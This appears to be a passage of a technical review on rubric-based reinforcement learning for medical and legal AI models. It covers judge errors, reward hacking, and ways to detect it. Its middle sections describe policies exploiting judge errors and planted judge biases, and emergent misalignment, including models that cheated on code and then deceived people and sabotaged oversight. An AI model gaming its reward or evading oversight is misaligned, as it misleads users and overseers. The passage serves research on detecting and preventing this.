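| One overall rating for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
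| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding up the criteria causes part of the loss. In blind comparisons where both policies had the same length limit, ProRubric's replies won 83% of the decided pairs against the summed policy's. The fever reply shrank to 5,277 characters and met both physician criteria, though a frightened parent would still have to read several hundred words.

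Partial credit also worked, as did a single overall rating, a form of implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues had already found better than a sum. Putting all the criteria in a single group produced similar answers, but every reply received the same reward in about two thirds of the GRPO groups, which wasted much of the training. The failure clauses raised appropriateness by 2.3 points on average. This effect was small compared with the differences between training runs, although it was positive in all three.

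ProRubric's 36.8 is also far below the untrained model's 54.1. On the larger Qwen3-8B, ProRubric scored 45.8, compared with 29.5 for the sum and 62.5 for the untrained model. The group scores are still added together, so extra material can still earn credit, and ProRubric's replies averaged 9,800 characters. The untrained model met fewer of the detailed criteria, so which policy is better depends on how much the additional content helps the user. For the parent at night, the untrained model may well be better.

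Imitation did better on this comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to copy model-written answers, each chosen by a rubric as the best of six. The model's appropriateness score rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench coverage matched ProRubric's. But the training also lowered its score on medical exam questions from 65.2 to 59.5, which ProRubric did not do. Using a rubric to select examples may therefore be safer than rewarding a policy for its rubric score over hundreds of steps, if the developer can accept losses on other measures.

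### Missing criteria and linked criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal and blamed rubrics that leave out important failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* partly supports this explanation. It tested one additional general criterion, that the reply should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person. With the criteria still summed, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. Grouping the original criteria had raised it to 34.9, and combining the new criterion with ProRubric raised it to 43.1, so the missing criterion and the sum both contributed to the problem. The test somewhat favours the new criterion, because it covers nearly the same things as the physician criteria used to measure appropriateness.

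Another method keeps the individual criteria but links those that depend on each other. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, reduce the credit for a criterion when the reply probably fails its prerequisite. With one prerequisite, the adjusted credit is

$$\hat{q} = p\,\big(\hat{q}_{\text{pre}} + (1-\hat{q}_{\text{pre}})\lambda\big),$$

where $p$ is the judge's estimate that the reply meets the criterion, $\hat{q}_{\text{pre}}$ is the estimate for the prerequisite, and $\lambda$ is the share of the credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. Suppose a reply clearly explains the tenant's options ($p=0.9$) but probably relies on the wrong state's law ($\hat{q}_{\text{pre}}=0.1$). With a strong link, the credit for the explanation falls from 0.9 to 0.25.

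They trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and with two alternatives, the ordinary sum and a version that removed all credit for a criterion when its prerequisite failed.

| Reward | HealthBench (500 questions) | PLawBench (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 56.7 | 68.4 |
| No credit without the prerequisite | 54.6 | 65.0 |
| Reduced credit | 62.9 | 75.2 |

The strict rule did worse than the sum, probably because one wrong verdict on a prerequisite can erase credit the reply deserves. ProRubric's partial-credit variant also did about as well as its strict groups. These results favour rules that connect the criteria without making everything depend on a single verdict. However, Lv and colleagues did not measure appropriateness separately, and the summed reward had also raised the HealthBench score while its answers became less appropriate.

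### Where a sum does less harm

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also compared four domains, using the same general criteria for directness, fit to the user, repetition and honesty about uncertainty. Under the summed reward, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in everyday dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The two judges that saw the replies without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy in writing. They also preferred it in dialogue, so the harm in that domain may be slight. They disagreed in science, apparently because one preferred more complete answers and the other more focused ones.

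The rubrics explain some of the difference. In medicine, naming an item without discussing it earned about a third as much as adding real content. In science, where a criterion might require deriving a particular value, naming an item earned nothing. The researchers could not explain why writing improved.

They did not train on law, which includes work of both kinds. A lawyer who asks for every exception to a landlord's duty to repair wants a complete list, and summing separate criteria may reward that well. On a test of research questions that reward broad coverage, the summed policy scored slightly higher than ProRubric, 62.9 to 61.1. A tenant with an eviction notice is closer to the parent of the feverish baby, because ten correct points about repair law cannot make up for a missed court date.

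## Errors of the judge and how training exploits them

A rubric produces accurate rewards only if the judge applies it correctly. Developers usually test a judge before training by comparing its grades with experts' grades on a sample of answers. A judge can pass this test and still give the policy wrong rewards during training, as Qwen2.5-72B did when it gave credit to empty answers.

### How well judges match experts

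Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two AI answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, while the experts agreed with each other 75% and 72% of the time. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement, so GPT-4 was roughly halfway between chance and the experts' level. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with each group by 4 points, or one question in 25.

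In the written explanations, one psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such faults and commented instead on how well an answer followed the instructions. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts preferred short answers that a patient could absorb. Lay people agreed with GPT-4 more often than the experts did.

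Newer models judge better. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. Legal annotators wrote the rubrics, an automatic scorer graded answers from about 30 models, and a human annotator confirmed which answer in each pair was better.

| Judge | Kind of model | Correct choices |
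|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Specialized reward model | 78.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Specialized reward model | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 75.7% |
| LegalOne-8B | Trained for legal tasks | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o | General | 74.6% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models are the safest choice for legal rewards. These models probably outperform specialized ones largely because they are bigger. The two best specialized models are small, and both beat Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size. Specialized training seems to help a small judge, but less than replacing it with a much stronger one.

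Giving the judge a reference answer also helps, raising Claude Opus 4.7 to 91.8% and Qwen3-8B to 82.3%. When Huang and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B on 39,000 pairs of legal answers, it reached 79.0% with one training method and fell to 73.0% with another. Asking judges to write their own rubric before choosing did not reliably help. Kimi K2.5 fell from 80.7% to 71.8%, perhaps because model-written rubrics tend to list general virtues such as clarity and miss the legal issue.

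The benchmark contains only pairs on which the automatic scorer and a human annotator agreed, which probably favours AI judges. Claude's score therefore does not show that it judges law better than people do, even though human annotators who rechecked 5% of the pairs agreed only 79.2% of the time. The pairs also had clearly different scores, whereas in training a judge has to rank several attempts by the same policy, which may differ much less.

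### What an agreement figure hides

Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate judges before using them to train Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions. They compared each judge's verdicts on single criteria with the majority verdict of a reference panel, made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Both kinds of error in the table are shares of all verdicts:

| Judge | Agrees with the panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
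|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B was the strong training judge and GPT-4o-mini the weak one. Even with 83% agreement with the panel, GPT-4o-mini would give a lot of undeserved credit, because the untrained policy fails most criteria. The panel gave that policy only about 25% of the available reward. If its answers meet 25 of 100 criteria, GPT-4o-mini would correctly credit 25 − 6.8 = 18.2 of those and wrongly credit 10.3 of the 75 they fail, so 36% of the credit it gives would be undeserved. For GPT-OSS-120B the figure would be 18%. These are rough estimates, because the 25% comes from weighted criteria and a stricter panel rule.

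In the same example, a judge that rejected every criterion would agree with the panel on 75 of the 100, more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B does. The policy would learn nothing from such a judge, so agreement alone can be a misleading measure of a judge's quality.

Undeserved credit is also more dangerous in training than missed credit. When the judge overlooks good advice, the policy loses some reward or learns to state the advice more plainly, but credit for missing or wrong advice lets the policy earn reward without giving good advice. A judge's errors follow patterns that the policy can learn. Random errors at GPT-4o-mini's rates would only slow learning, because about 59% of the difference in reward between met and unmet criteria would remain.

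Comparing the judges with human experts would not have revealed the danger either. GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 0.763 against medical experts' verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.802. GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run, so a developer might accept that small difference to save money.

### Measuring exploitation during training

To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its answers to 300 test questions every 25 training steps. They looked only at criteria that the training judge credited at the new checkpoint but not at the one before. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected:

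$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, n_k(t)\, x_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\, n_k(t)}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $n_k(t)$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited it at checkpoint $t$, and $x_k(t)$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the panel unanimously rejects the one with a weight of 3, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. A criterion that only two panel members reject does not count, so the measure probably understates the problem.

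With the weak judge, the rate in medicine rose from 39% to 65% during training, so by the end about two thirds of what the policy had newly "learned" was an error by the judge. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% and did not trend upward. The results in science were similar. The rate rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and ranged from 19% to 28% under the strong one. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points.

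The rate could have risen partly because the policy had run out of real improvements, so that most new credits were errors. The policy also lost some of its earlier improvement. The panel's reward for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. On HealthBench, the policy's score rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

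### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge had gone wrong in 53,447 cases, then sorted the descriptions into three types. In the case of the feverish infant, the errors could look like this:

| The judge's error | Share of cases | Criterion | Reply that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Asks the baby's age and says that a baby under three months needs prompt assessment | Asks the baby's age |
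| Reads in something unstated | 34.6% | Says that a baby who is hard to wake needs emergency care | "Keep a close eye on your baby" |
| Accepts something merely related | 29.4% | Tells the parent to call the emergency number | Suggests making a doctor's appointment |

All three replies are on the right subject, so their errors are easy to overlook, but the part missing from each could determine how quickly the baby gets care.

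The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both judges already had instructions to credit a criterion only if the reply met every part of it, so more careful wording may not help much. Splitting a compound criterion in two would prevent some of the partial matches. But if the developer adds up the verdicts, splitting would also create more small criteria that a reply can meet to offset a serious omission.

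### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models as judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that does not require a judge. They found one by showing the policy the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in front of it. The software then calculates how probable those answers are with the rubric and without it. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

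$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big).$$

For example, suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it. The gap is $\ln(0.45/0.60) = -0.29$. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.55, the gap narrows to −0.09. The policy is then more likely to write, without the rubric, what it would write with it.

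This works because the panel scored even the untrained model 0.75 when it could read the medical rubrics, about twice the highest score of the policy trained with the weak judge, which could not see them. The answers written with the rubric are therefore a good standard that does not depend on the training judge.

The gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's reward peaked, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training. The weak judge's own reward would not have helped with that decision, because it was at or near its highest at the end of training. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the best checkpoint instead of the last would have gained only 0.45 to 1.81 points on a 100-point scale.

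The method also depends on a correct rubric. If the rubric rewards long lists, the policy will write long lists when it sees the rubric, and the gap will narrow as it learns to write them without seeing it.

### Better verdicts, worse replies

This limitation matters because the strong judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare answers to 500 medical questions from the untrained model and from the policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

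The panel also rated both on a scale from 1 to 7, again without the rubrics:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. The share of the rubrics' requested safety disclaimers, such as "see a doctor", that appeared in replies rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase of any type of criterion, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly.

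The comparison without rubrics may have exaggerated the difference because its instructions were to count false claims and to rate a short, accurate reply above a long list with several errors. On HealthBench questions, whose criteria place more weight on avoiding faults, the panel's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Still, the stronger judge only roughly halved the decline in quality, and even a judge that applied these rubrics perfectly would probably not have prevented it.

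### Finding out when hacking began

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when the policy started to exploit the judge, so methods for detecting the exploitation are hard to test. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this by deliberately planting the judge's errors. They trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary rubric judge but added 0.5 to the reward whenever a reply had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. They recorded the ordinary score separately, so they could see when the policy began to collect the bonus instead of improving.

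On HealthBench questions, the policy began exploiting the judge's preference for blessings at about step 68, for particular words at step 91 and for self-praise at step 460. It never learned to exploit the preference for layout. The order matches how often the features appeared in good replies early in training. Blessings were about equally common in good and bad replies, so training on the real task did not discourage them. Self-praise was more common in bad replies, and the policy took much longer to learn that the judge rewarded it. A policy may therefore exploit a judge's preference early if the preferred feature, such as a kind tone, already accompanies good advice.

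The planted errors also differed in how much they harmed performance. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted error raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words still raised the score to 44.4, and training with a bonus for blessings raised it to 43.2, but the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Wang, Hao and colleagues then asked several AI systems to find the start of the hacking from the training logs, without access to the ordinary score. Their own agent could compare replies from different stages, run calculations and narrow down when a change occurred. It detected the hacking in all six affected runs, three on HealthBench and three on general instructions. For the HealthBench runs, the best version's estimates were within seven steps of the reference. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking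 in all three HealthBench runs. A reply that ends by wishing the patient well looks harmless unless nearly every other reply ends the same way.

General coding agents also detected all six cases but were usually less accurate about the timing. Each of these runs contained a single, fairly large planted error, so the results do not show how well the agents would tell several smaller errors apart, or how often they would raise a false alarm about a run with no planted error.

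### When wrong advice earns the reward

A policy that exploits its judge may give worse medical advice, and it might also behave harmfully in other areas. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after they trained it to write insecure code. They called this **emergent misalignment**, meaning harmful behaviour that spreads well beyond the subject of the training.

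Earlier researchers had caused emergent misalignment by training a model to imitate bad examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that a reward can have the same effect. They trained copies of the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about health, law, car maintenance or code, and other copies with one that rewarded accurate answers. Then they asked the models 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted the answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

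The models rewarded for inaccuracy became more misaligned as training continued, and the effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. A reward contains no malicious text to copy, so the researchers suspect that the model had already learned from its original training data how a malicious character behaves, and that the reward made this character more likely to appear. Some of the models' written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy" persona. The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

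About ten of the 44 questions concern health, so the model trained on wrong health advice was partly tested on the subject of its training. More importantly, these graders were meant to reward wrong answers, whereas a weak judge mostly rewards answers that leave something out, many of which are still partly right. Mahmoud and colleagues found that false claims increased as training went on, but they tested only medical and science answers and did not look for malicious behaviour elsewhere.

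Two other experiments by the OpenAI researchers come closer to what an ordinary developer might face. In one, they trained GPT-4o to imitate mixtures of correct and subtly wrong health answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong, whereas with code it appeared when 75% of the examples were insecure. The internal pattern became more active at 5%, when the model's answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment. In the other experiment, models learned to cheat on real programming problems. They then deceived people more often and were more likely to sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly malicious. The researchers warn that undetected reward hacking in areas that people cannot check well could spread in a similar way.

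### Bad medical advice in other models

Turner and colleagues made the effect easier to study by training small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. According to the OpenAI paper, a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one trained on each subject, with 168 questions outside their training. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

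Researchers have to exclude answers about the training subject from such counts. A model trained on risky financial advice will give more of it when asked how to make a quick buck, one of the questions in Turner and colleagues' test. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore uses a separate check to remove such answers.

Training on reckless medical advice seems to cause misalignment more reliably than training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on each. Insecure code made only two of them consistently misaligned, but medical advice affected all 12, and larger models more strongly. With code, they could usually stop training before the misalignment appeared and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned. They could never do this with medical advice, where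 misalignment appeared after about 39% of the training progress.

Part of this difference comes from the test, which includes questions about harm and human safety that are close to reckless medical advice. Only seven of the 12 medical models also became less truthful on a general test. The models in this experiment had learned to give reckless advice, which a developer of a medical assistant would not want to keep. That developer should find and remove rewards for wrong advice, since stopping training early may not be enough.

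### How large the effect is

Misalignment rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained models on harmless but unusual preferences in art and on crude toilet humour. Under the usual judging method, 5.9% and 4.5% of the models' coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned, about as many as other researchers had reported for some deliberately harmful training sets. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that training on wrong advice has caused broader misalignment, though this measurement problem cannot explain rates above 25%.

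The effect may also depend on superficial features of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to remove it at once, but after adjusting superficial differences between the datasets, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and aligned again. In the OpenAI researchers' experiments, about 120 examples of secure code had also removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, and a similar number of correct health answers had removed nearly all of it.

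Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models trained on 13 datasets, using 3,202 test items. They measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, excluded items on the training subject, and trained control models on the same questions with good answers. The controls hardly changed. To compare behaviours that were common from the start with rare ones, they calculated

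$$\Delta_b = \frac{r'_b - r_b}{1 - r_b},$$

where $r_b$ is the rate of behaviour $b$ before training and $r'_b$ the rate afterwards. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now always behaves badly.

The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models changed least, which may be a sign of progress, though Qwen3.8-27B may have been harder to change because it has an unusual design and the training method could not alter some of its main components. Ministral-3-14B also lost some of its general ability, which may account for part of its high score. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, though their largest model had 70 billion parameters and Schreiber and Goldstein's had 671 billion.

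A small average change can also hide a large change in one behaviour. Gemma-4-31B, the other new model, averaged only 0.079, but its value for deception was 0.425. In a model that was deceptive on half of the test items before training, a change of that size would raise the rate to 71%. Many studies measure misalignment with only eight general questions, and in Domingues and colleagues' data, models with identical scores on those questions often differed most in deception. Developers who train a medical or legal assistant with an imperfect judge would therefore need to test for deception directly, including on subjects the training never covered.

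## Supervising the reasoning as well as the conclusion

A judge that sees only the final advice cannot tell whether the policy reached it for a good reason. Developers can score the reasoning too, but they need a standard for it, and experts seldom write their full reasoning down. A doctor who examines the feverish baby may note only "viral illness, fluids, return if worse", leaving out that they considered meningitis and a urinary infection, and why each was unlikely. A lawyer who tells the tenant to keep paying rent may have decided that the landlord's text messages are irrelevant and that the risk of eviction outweighs a month's rent, without mentioning either.

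Court judgments contain more reasoning than most professional documents, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe them in *LegalOne* as after-the-fact summaries, written for other professionals, that often omit steps such as identifying the disputed issue. To train a family of Chinese legal models, the researchers had a general-purpose model reconstruct the missing steps. They worked with senior practitioners to divide the task of predicting a judgment into five stages: finding the facts, identifying the issues, retrieving the rules, applying them and drawing a conclusion. The model received expert instructions at each stage and could search statutes and precedents. A strong model then merged the outputs into one argument.

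The largest model that imitated these arguments scored 52.6% on questions from the Chinese bar exam, compared with 44.6% for the official reasoning version of the same base model. The smallest model scored slightly lower than its official counterpart. The reconstructed arguments are plausible, but nobody knows whether the judges reasoned that way.

### How a lucky guess earns the reward

*MedPRMBench* (2026) distinguishes outcome reward models, which give a whole line of reasoning one score for correctness, from process reward models, which score each step. An outcome reward based only on the conclusion also reinforces correct guesses. Suppose a policy can work out 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. If each question has two possible conclusions, such as a lease clause being enforceable or unenforceable, the policy is right 70% of the time, and 43% of its correct answers are guesses.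 That share falls to 27% with four options and 9% with 16. Li and colleagues used 16 options in one stage of their reinforcement learning to reduce this problem.

When a guess is correct, GRPO reinforces the faulty reasoning along with the conclusion. Many of these errors cancel out over thousands of questions, but a bad rule that usually gives the right answer can survive. For example, a policy might learn that any clause that burdens a tenant is void, which would give the wrong answer when such a clause is valid. *MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which a model jumps to "chemical burn" without considering the key pathological findings, a conclusion that might be right by coincidence.

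Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) show in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* how much the number of possible answers can matter. They studied a training method for questions without an answer key, which rewards answers that agree with the majority of the policy's own attempts. On competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose steadily when the policy wrote its own answers. When the same problems came with four options, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Wrong answers that the policy writes itself tend to differ from one another, so few of them match a wrong majority. With four options, different mistakes often lead to the same letter, which can then become the majority and earn the reward. An answer key would prevent a wrong majority from being rewarded, but it would still reward lucky guesses.

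### Turning court judgments into trees of issues

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) uses court judgments as a standard for reasoning. Its dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 Korean civil and administrative cases. A model reads the facts and the plaintiff's claim, predicts the court's final order and explains its prediction in a reasoning trace. The researchers excluded case types that often depend on a judge's discretion, such as compensation for pain and suffering, so that the law would determine a single correct order.

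Gemini 2.0 Flash converted each judgment into a tree. The plaintiff's claim and the court's order are at the top. The issues on which the claim depends are below them, each with a party's argument and the court's conclusion. The median case has seven issues. In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sue the insurer after a death. They win only if the death was an accident, which requires a sudden, fortuitous and external event. Whether it was external depends on whether the man choked or fainted because of an existing condition.

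A judge then checks each issue separately. It decides whether the trace raises the issue and, if so, whether the trace reaches the court's conclusion. If there are $N$ issues below the top, the score is

$$S = 5f + \frac{2}{N}\,n_{\text{covered}} + \frac{3}{N}\,n_{\text{correct}},$$

where $f$ is 1 if the final order is right and 0 otherwise, $n_{\text{covered}}$ is the number of issues that the trace raises, and $n_{\text{correct}}$ is the number that it both raises and decides correctly. The maximum is 10. In a case with four issues, the scores could look like this:

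| Final order | Issues raised | Issues decided correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Wrong | 4 | 3 | 4.25 |
| Right | 1 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Right | 4 | 3 | 9.25 |

A correct guess with no analysis still scores higher than a careful trace that ends with the wrong order. But when all the answers in a GRPO group predict the same order, the algorithm can still rank them using the issues.

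Two groups of Korean lawyers scored the same 44 traces and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between the lawyers and commercial models from OpenAI and Google ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. The smallest Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, reached only 0.20. The AI judges tended to score too generously because they treated similar legal concepts as the same.

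### Rewarding the trace or only the order

Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma-3-4B with the ten-point score as its reward, and another that received ten points for the right order and nothing for its analysis. Gemma-3-27B judged the answers during training, and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the answers to the 300 test cases.

| Model | Average score out of 10 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, no further training | 4.02 | – |
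| Gemma-3-4B, final-order reward | 4.31 | 18.6 hours |
| Gemma-3-4B, trace reward | 4.77 | 41.6 hours |
| Gemma-3-27B, no further training | 4.82 | – |

The comparison favours the trace reward because the test uses the same score. More impressively, the copy trained on traces also predicted the final order better than the copy trained only to predict that order. Partial credit probably helped in difficult cases, where all the attempts may get the order wrong.

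Training with the trace reward took 2.2 times as long as with the final-order reward on the same eight GPUs, half of which ran the judge. The gains per hour were similar, at 0.018 points for the trace reward and 0.016 for the final-order reward. Lee and colleagues could do only one run of each, so chance may account for some of the difference.

After training on the trace reward, the model decided more issues correctly but raised fewer of them. The score never deducts points for raising an issue, so the reward must have discouraged it indirectly. In an earlier analysis, getting a smaller issue wrong harmed the larger conclusion above it more than leaving the issue out did. The model may therefore have learned to avoid doubtful issues, which are often the ones a client most needs to know about. Giving the untrained model relevant statutes and precedents improved both coverage and correctness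 and added about 0.4 points. The researchers suggest combining this with reinforcement learning but did not test it.

A tree built from a judgment also contains only what the parties argued and the court decided. If the tenant's lawyer overlooked a defence, a trace that includes it gets no credit for it.

### Smaller rewards for legal reasoning

Cai and colleagues gave reasoning much less weight in Unilaw-R1, up to 0.2 points compared with 0.9 for the right answer. Their judge checks for proper citations and for a legal syllogism, which applies a general rule to the facts to reach a conclusion. GRPO can give those 0.2 points more influence than their size suggests. If four answers all choose the right option and the judge gives their reasoning 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 points, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. When only some of the answers are right, the 0.9 points largely determine the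 advantages. The reasoning reward therefore has the most effect on questions that the policy consistently gets right or consistently gets wrong.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal∆*, avoid judging the reasoning directly. They measure how much it raises the policy's confidence in its answer. Apart from a reward for format, the policy earns

$$R = R_{\text{legal}} \times \sigma(0.2\,\Delta Q),$$

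where $R_{\text{legal}}$ is the score for the answer. $\Delta Q$ is the answer's average logit with the reasoning minus its average logit without it. (A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities.) The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the reasoning raises the average logit by 5, a fully correct answer earns 0.73. It earns 0.50 if the logit stays the same and 0.27 if it falls by 5. A wrong answer earns nothing, however confident the policy is.

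A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 73.45 on five legal tasks with this reward, and 70.48 when Dai and colleagues removed the confidence term. Nearly three quarters of the difference came from predicting criminal sentences, where accuracy was 56.2% without the term and 67.1% with it.

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes using each extra reward only while it helps. The main task reward stays on throughout training. Six auxiliary rewards are used one at a time, covering things such as output format, formal style, whether the cited statutes exist and whether they support the conclusion. If the best score on a separate set of cases has barely improved over the last four evaluations, the software switches off the current auxiliary reward, restores the best saved version of the model and switches on the next reward.

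Imitation raised Qwen3-8B's score on a benchmark of Chinese judgments from 0.641 to 0.767. Training with this schedule then raised it only slightly, to 0.779. The score was 0.768 with the main reward alone and stayed at 0.767 with all the rewards at once.

### Checking legal rules with a proof kernel

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose an exact check for parts of legal reasoning. A language model would translate a statute into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for law. A small program called a kernel, similar to the proof checkers used in mathematics, would then test the translation. The reward would be full if the translation is well formed and passes tests drawn from legal commentaries and worked examples, partial if it is well formed but fails some checks, and zero if it is malformed.

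This method works well for deadlines. If a one-month period under German law begins when someone receives a letter on 30 January 2026, it ends on 28 February, because February has no 30th. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday, 2 March. The kernel could prove that the translated rules never produce a deadline earlier than the letter. Catala also represents general rules with exceptions, and its programs report a conflict when two exceptions apply at once, which can reveal an ambiguity in the statute.

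The method cannot fully check arguments that depend on terms such as "reasonable", which legal philosophers call open-textured because their meaning is unsettled in borderline cases. Suppose a statute requires a landlord to make repairs within a reasonable time, and the tenant has had no heating for nine days. If the law lists factors to consider, the kernel can check that the argument addresses each one and that the conclusion follows from the findings on them, but it cannot check whether nine days is too long.

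Heydari and Leowald reply that precedents gradually settle such questions. Suppose a court decides that a ban on vehicles in a park covers mopeds because their speed endangers pedestrians. The same reason settles the case of a motorized scooter. But an ambulance raises a consideration the court has not weighed, so the moped decision does not settle whether the ban covers it. The tenant's case may also depend on a new fact, and someone still has to decide which precedents it resembles.

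The kernel also cannot check whether the translation matches the law. A translation that omits the weekend rule could be consistent and still give the wrong deadline. Testing translations on worked examples would catch some of these mistakes, but a policy might learn to pass the available tests while mistranslating the rest of the statute. Heydari and Leowald argue that a policy cannot game a sound checker, but this is true only of what the checker covers. They have not yet compared their design with existing legal AI. In a study they cite, GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala with valid syntax 88.8% of the time, but that figure does not measure how often the translations got the law right.

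### Scoring medical reasoning step by step

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that can search for medical evidence before answering exam questions. Its 15 criteria follow the five steps of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision. Clinicians helped write the criteria. Software then merged overlapping ones and removed those that almost all attempts met or almost all failed.

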